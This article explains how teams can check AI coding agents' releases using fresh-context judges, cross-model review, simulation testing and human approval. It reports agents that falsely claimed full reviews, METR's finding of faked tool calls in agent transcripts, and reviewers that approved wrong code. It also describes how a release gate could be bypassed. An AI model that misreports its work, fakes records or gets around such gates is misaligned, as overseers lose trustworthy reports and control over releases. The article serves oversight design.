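Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version checked, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. For the checkout service, the agent might write: "From 14:00 to 15:00, the new build served 36,000 canary requests. A search for payment timeouts found none, compared with 36 in the control. I have not compared our orders with the provider's payments, and the provider had no outage in this hour." The last sentence covers the two dangers that the logs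 can't rule out, double charges and an overload during an outage.

The agent shouldn't compile the underlying record itself. Smyth and colleagues could detect false claims of a full review because their software had captured every tool call. A team can do the same by having its monitoring system automatically save each query and its raw results where the agent can read but not write. Even a transcript can be unreliable if an agent can tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

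### A fresh context with the raw evidence

The simplest remedy for lenient judgement is to have a new session judge the change. The team gives this session the original request, the diff, the limits chosen before the release and the raw query results, but not the agent's own verdict or the conversation in which it wrote the change. The new session can use the same model. For GPT-5, moving to a fresh context alone raised the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99.

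The new session costs a little more than a follow-up question in the old conversation, but for a release that affects every customer, the more reliable verdict is worth it. In a new session the model has to read the evidence from the beginning. A follow-up can reuse stored computation, which Khullar and colleagues note makes it tempting.

Bouzenia and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in AnalysisAgent, the agent with the smallest gap in their results. When the agent claims to have finished, a separate call to the same model judges the claim from summaries of the work, recent output and the locations of the result files, without seeing the agent's full conversation or reasoning. If the judge rejects the claim, the agent has to continue. In single runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, verified success was 69% without a judge, 89% with this judge and 80% with a judge from another model. The difference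 between the two judges is about three of the 35 tasks, which could easily be chance.

The judge helped mainly by sending the agent back to work. Converted into task counts, the results are about 34 claimed successes with the judge, 31 of them real, and about 27 without it, 24 of them real. About three claims were false either way. A team that adds such a judge can expect more finished work, but some claims the judge approves may still be false.

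A fresh session can judge only the evidence it receives. If the author's queries left out the provider's payment records, the new session will see a canary with no timeouts and approve it. The team can reduce this risk by letting the new session run its own queries, based on the request rather than the author's list. The team should also decide in advance how long to watch the canary, because a second judge who sees only one successful write has no more reason to doubt the change than the first judge had.

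Starting a new session doesn't prevent overclaiming either. Smyth and colleagues tested agents in new sessions, reviewing files that the agents hadn't written, and the agents still claimed to have read files they never opened. If a separate agent judges a change in a new session, its report therefore needs the same automatic record of queries as the report from the agent that wrote the change.

A fresh context also doesn't change the model's knowledge. If the session that wrote the code treated a timed-out payment as one that took no money, a second session of the same model may well do the same.

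## What independent review adds

A fresh session can't correct the model's own false beliefs, but a different model, a fixed program or a person might. How much a second check adds depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose the author's own check misses a share p of faulty releases, and the reviewer misses a share q. The share that gets past both is:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

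Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 20% of faulty releases. If their misses are unrelated (correlation r = 0), only 4% of faulty releases get past both. If r is 0.5, 12% do. If the reviewer always misses the same ones as the author, 20% still do, and the review adds nothing.

| Reviewer | Author's mistakes it can avoid | Author's mistakes it may share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | Leniency towards its own recent work, and assumptions from the old conversation | Anything the model wrongly believes, such as that a timed-out payment took no money |
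| A different model | Gaps in one model's knowledge | Mistakes common to most models, and misreadings of an unclear request |
| A fixed program | Leniency and overclaiming, because it applies the same rule every time | Any wrong assumption made by whoever wrote the program |
| A person | Gaps common to language models, and ignorance of the company's unwritten rules | Misreadings of an unclear request, and anything that takes too long to check |

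### Mistakes that separate authors share

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' answers to a vote. Voting works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

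In the original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities worked from one missile-defence specification without talking to each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, notably in geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed all 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

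The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so a second agent from another company could easily have approved it.

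Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting therefore removed isolated mistakes much better than shared ones. At least 5% of the groups still failed on 419 inputs.

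Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. Taking a vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which ordinary tests often leave out. Asking a model to reason step by step or to try an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so changing the prompt is probably a weak substitute for using a different model.

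Models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

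Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, by contrast, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, and both used older models, so it isn't clear whether today's best models share more mistakes or fewer. A team can measure the overlap for its own pair of models by giving both the same set of known faults and counting how many both miss.

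### Models as reviewers

A reviewer has an easier task than a second author because it only has to notice a mistake. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small, and a matching program determined which errors each review had found. Claude scored better on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, so the results don't support always preferring a different model. Neither reviewer in the mixed pair found the other 65 errors.

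A different model also makes its own factual errors. In Song's study, about 9% of the other models' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were incorrect reports that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

Such mistakes matter more if the reviewer can edit the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had one model write solutions to programming problems and then had either the same model or a different one revise them. Review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts by 18.1 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.7 was the reviewer and by 12.9 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work. GPT-5.5's self-review fixed 21 drafts and broke six correct ones. Claude's drafts were better before review. Claude's review of them fixed three and broke three, and GPT-5.5's review made the results significantly worse. It is safer for a reviewer to report problems without editing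 the code, or for every test to run again after it makes a change.

Newer models do little better than chance when they have to accept or reject a whole change. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judge 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time on average. The lenient ones, which included all the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

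Approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of correct changes and 80% of wrong ones, which would make it about as good as any of the ten. If 20% of all changes are wrong, about 17% of the approved ones will still be wrong.

A program that ran tests was much more useful. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 series of 20 coding requests, with each request building on the code left from the previous one. Agents working alone completed 51% of the series on average. They completed 59% when an outside program ran hidden tests after every request. If the tests failed, the program reported only that verification had failed, and the agent had one chance to fix the code.

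For two of the models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. A release check should therefore report the specific failure, such as 18 orders with two charges, and not just that the canary failed. With the extra repairs, the share of series in which agents broke previously working behaviour rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

These tests had a big advantage over most checks on new work, because the projects' developers had written them and had already decided what correct behaviour was.

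### What reading finds and what running finds

In June 2026, Anthropic published one of the few estimates of how many production bugs automated review could prevent. It estimated that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they went live if it had read every change. That is a substantial gain, because skilled engineers had written the code and it had passed the checks in place at the time, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it studied or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

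The same month, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, described reviews by several Claude agents with different perspectives and said that "we catch pretty much every bug", according to Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026). He gave no count, and nobody can count the bugs that both reviewers and users missed. The estimate based on past incidents is better evidence because it starts from faults that caused harm.

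More is known about how often the reviewer's findings are correct. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of them as wrong. The reviewer finds something to report on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, and a review takes about 20 minutes. In one case, it found that a routine-looking one-line change would have broken a service's login checks, which the engineer admitted they would have missed.

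These results are consistent with the poor scores in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, because a reviewer can be right about almost every problem it reports and still miss the one that makes a change fail. A team can therefore take the reviewer's findings seriously without treating a review with no findings as proof that the code works.

Reading code is most valuable when the code rarely runs. Developers of a group of open-source storage tools found that many of the faults their AI reviews caught were in error paths, the code that handles failures (storaged, 2026). Automated tests seldom reach that code. The checkout retry is an error path, and a reviewer who knows payments could see from the diff alone that the repeated calls have no shared identifier.

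Reading the code can also expose faults that cause no visible error. In TrueNAS, a storage system, Anthropic's reviewer found an old bug next to the code under review that was erasing a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation.

Other faults depend on timing and are hard to spot by reading the code. Engineers at Datadog used agents to build Helix, a service that stores streams of messages. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes a version of Helix that discarded its in-memory copy of some data before the disk had safely stored it. The data was lost only if the disk failed at that moment, because Helix never retried the write. Each step looks reasonable to a reviewer.

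The engineers found it with deterministic simulation testing, which runs the real code with a simulated clock and adds disk, network and machine failures at random moments. The same starting number always produces the same sequence, so an agent can replay a failure exactly and trace it to a line of code. A run takes about five seconds. The team ran 500 different sequences for each component and later 10 million across all components.

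A simulation like this could find the double charges in the checkout service even if its author had never thought of them. It would only need to drop replies from the payment provider at random, as networks sometimes do, and check that no order has two charges. Someone still has to state that rule and include the provider's charges in the simulation.

Running the code also shows how much it uses of resources such as memory. Another Datadog project, an agent-written replacement for the database Redis, was about as fast as the original in staging but used eight times as much memory, partly because the code reserved a block of memory at startup for a speed test. A reviewer could have read that line without realizing how much memory the program would use in total. Given the measurements, the agent cut memory use by 87%.

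A reviewer who reads only the diff may miss what the change breaks elsewhere. In Cuadron and Gupta's series, nine of the ten models failed most often by breaking behaviour they weren't asked to change. Existing tests catch this if they cover that behaviour.

### Whether a person should approve every change

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI lets people review changes but doesn't require it. The agent reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the change until all the reviewing agents approve it. Three engineers merged about 1,500 changes this way in five months and ended up with roughly a million lines of code.

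The strongest argument for this is the time it would take to read every change. A million lines over 1,500 changes is about 670 lines per change. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a careful reader would need more than two hours for each. Every engineer on the team produced 3.5 changes a day, so reading them all would have filled the working day.

People still choose the work, turn users' complaints into criteria for success and check the results. The agents' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because reviewers can miss the same problems and a lenient reviewer approves almost anything. Lopopolo limits the argument to teams whose agents produce far more than people can read, and writes that the same policy would be irresponsible elsewhere.

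Datadog's engineers make a stronger case, because they replaced most of the code reading with automated checks that run the code. In both of their projects, these checks became the main way of ensuring the code was correct. Keles and colleagues argue that a review protects only the change being reviewed, while a rule added to the simulation also protects every later change. Stating such rules takes two to three times as much effort as writing the code. People defined the rules, strengthened the simulation, set the targets and approved changes to the architecture.

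This approach suits systems whose correct behaviour is easy to state. One rule for Helix is that every message it has acknowledged must be available to read. A shop can write a clear rule about charges, but not about whether customers will understand a new payment page. The evidence also comes from staging, where Helix handled about 10,000 messages a second, and from a company that sells monitoring software.

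Keles and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that checks based on incomplete rules can create confidence in a faulty system. They propose correcting the rules by comparing them with production telemetry. This works for faults that appear in telemetry, but a double charge would get past both unless someone had thought to count charges.

Anthropic says its testing and release team requires every change to have a named human owner, get approval before it merges and go through the same automated checks. The company's engineers still ship about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, so required approval hasn't prevented fast growth in output.

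One good reason for a rule like this is that agents can't use knowledge that exists only in chat threads or people's heads, as Lopopolo points out. OpenAI's team keeps copying such knowledge into its files, but until that work is complete, a person may be the only reviewer who knows that the shop has promised not to charge customers before their goods leave the warehouse. Another reason is that some systems affect many others. Anthropic's team maintains the tests that everyone else relies on, so a fault there can hide faults in many other products.

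Reviewers can approve a change without reading it closely. Before Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, 16% of changes received substantive comments, compared with 54% afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. Some of the other 84% presumably needed none, but the increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing a lot. Anthropic also expects human review to become a bottleneck.

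It is sensible for most teams to have people review fewer changes more carefully, focusing on code that handles money, access rights or stored data, and on the tests and rules used to check everything else. A change to a button's colour doesn't need expert review, but the retry change is worth half an hour with someone who knows payments, because it is short and its fault charges customers twice.

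Outage statistics don't settle the dispute. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) reports that AI created 1.7 times as many bugs as people did and that outages rose in 2025. CodeRabbit's *Why 2025 was the year the internet kept breaking* links the rise to AI-written code, but CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers accept that link.

If AI-written code and outages both rise in the same year, that is weak evidence that the code caused the outages. A company that merges eight times as much code should expect roughly eight times as many bugs, even if the code is no worse. To show that AI-written code causes more outages, researchers would need to trace incidents to individual changes and compare incident rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk.

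### Dividing the authority

The agent that wrote a change can still help check it by proposing metrics, searching the logs and explaining what it sees, as long as it can't alter the criteria the change must meet for release.

That standard has to be set before the canary starts. For the retry change, it might require the canary to handle 36,000 requests before a verdict, with no more failures than the control and no order charged twice. Someone other than the author should approve the standard, preferably by starting from the original request. If the agent then changes the code in response to the canary's results, those results can't confirm the new version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires fresh data after every such change, so the canary has to start again.

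The agent that wrote a change shouldn't be able to weaken the tests or alerts that check it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that build software with Claude, recommends writing a test that reproduces the bug, confirming that it fails, then saving it and blocking the agent from editing it during the fix. Alerts need the same protection. An agent can suggest a looser limit when an alert keeps firing for no reason, but a person or a separate process should decide whether to adopt it.

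Restrictions on access are stronger than written instructions or simple filters. The guide's example of a release gate is a short script that blocks any command containing both "deploy" and "production" unless someone has authorised the release. An agent that started a release through a script with a different name would bypass the gate, perhaps by accident. The guide also recommends that agents hold no production credentials by default. This closes the gap, because no command can release anything without credentials.

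Automatic rollback works best as a separate program. It should undo the release at the agreed limit, whether or not the agent's session is still open. The agent may roll back sooner if it sees a problem the program doesn't measure, but it shouldn't be able to cancel a rollback or send the new version more traffic than the program allows. The agent's mistakes would then mostly cause delays, which usually do less harm than a bad release.

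Other people can check the agent's account only if they have the raw records, saved where the agent can't change them. If each agent also acts under its own identity, as Anthropic's guide recommends, the records distinguish the agent's actions from those of the engineer who started it. Logs can contain text that outsiders wrote, so any agent that reads them should treat that text as data and never as instructions.

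How much an agent may do alone should depend on where it is working and what the team can undo. Anthropic's guide lets agents deploy freely in development but, as mentioned earlier, requires a person to authorise production releases. A team could relax the production rule for changes that are easy to reverse. The shop might divide its production changes like this:

| Change | Can the team undo it? | What the agent may do alone |
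|---|---|---|
| New wording on a button | Yes, within minutes | Release it, with automatic rollback |
| Retrying requests for product details | Yes, though the extra load may cause trouble first | Start a small canary, which a separate program widens |
| Retrying payments | Only partly, because customers need refunds | Test it in staging and prepare the canary for a person to approve |
| Deleting a column of customer data | No, unless a backup exists | Prepare the change and test the backup for a person to approve |
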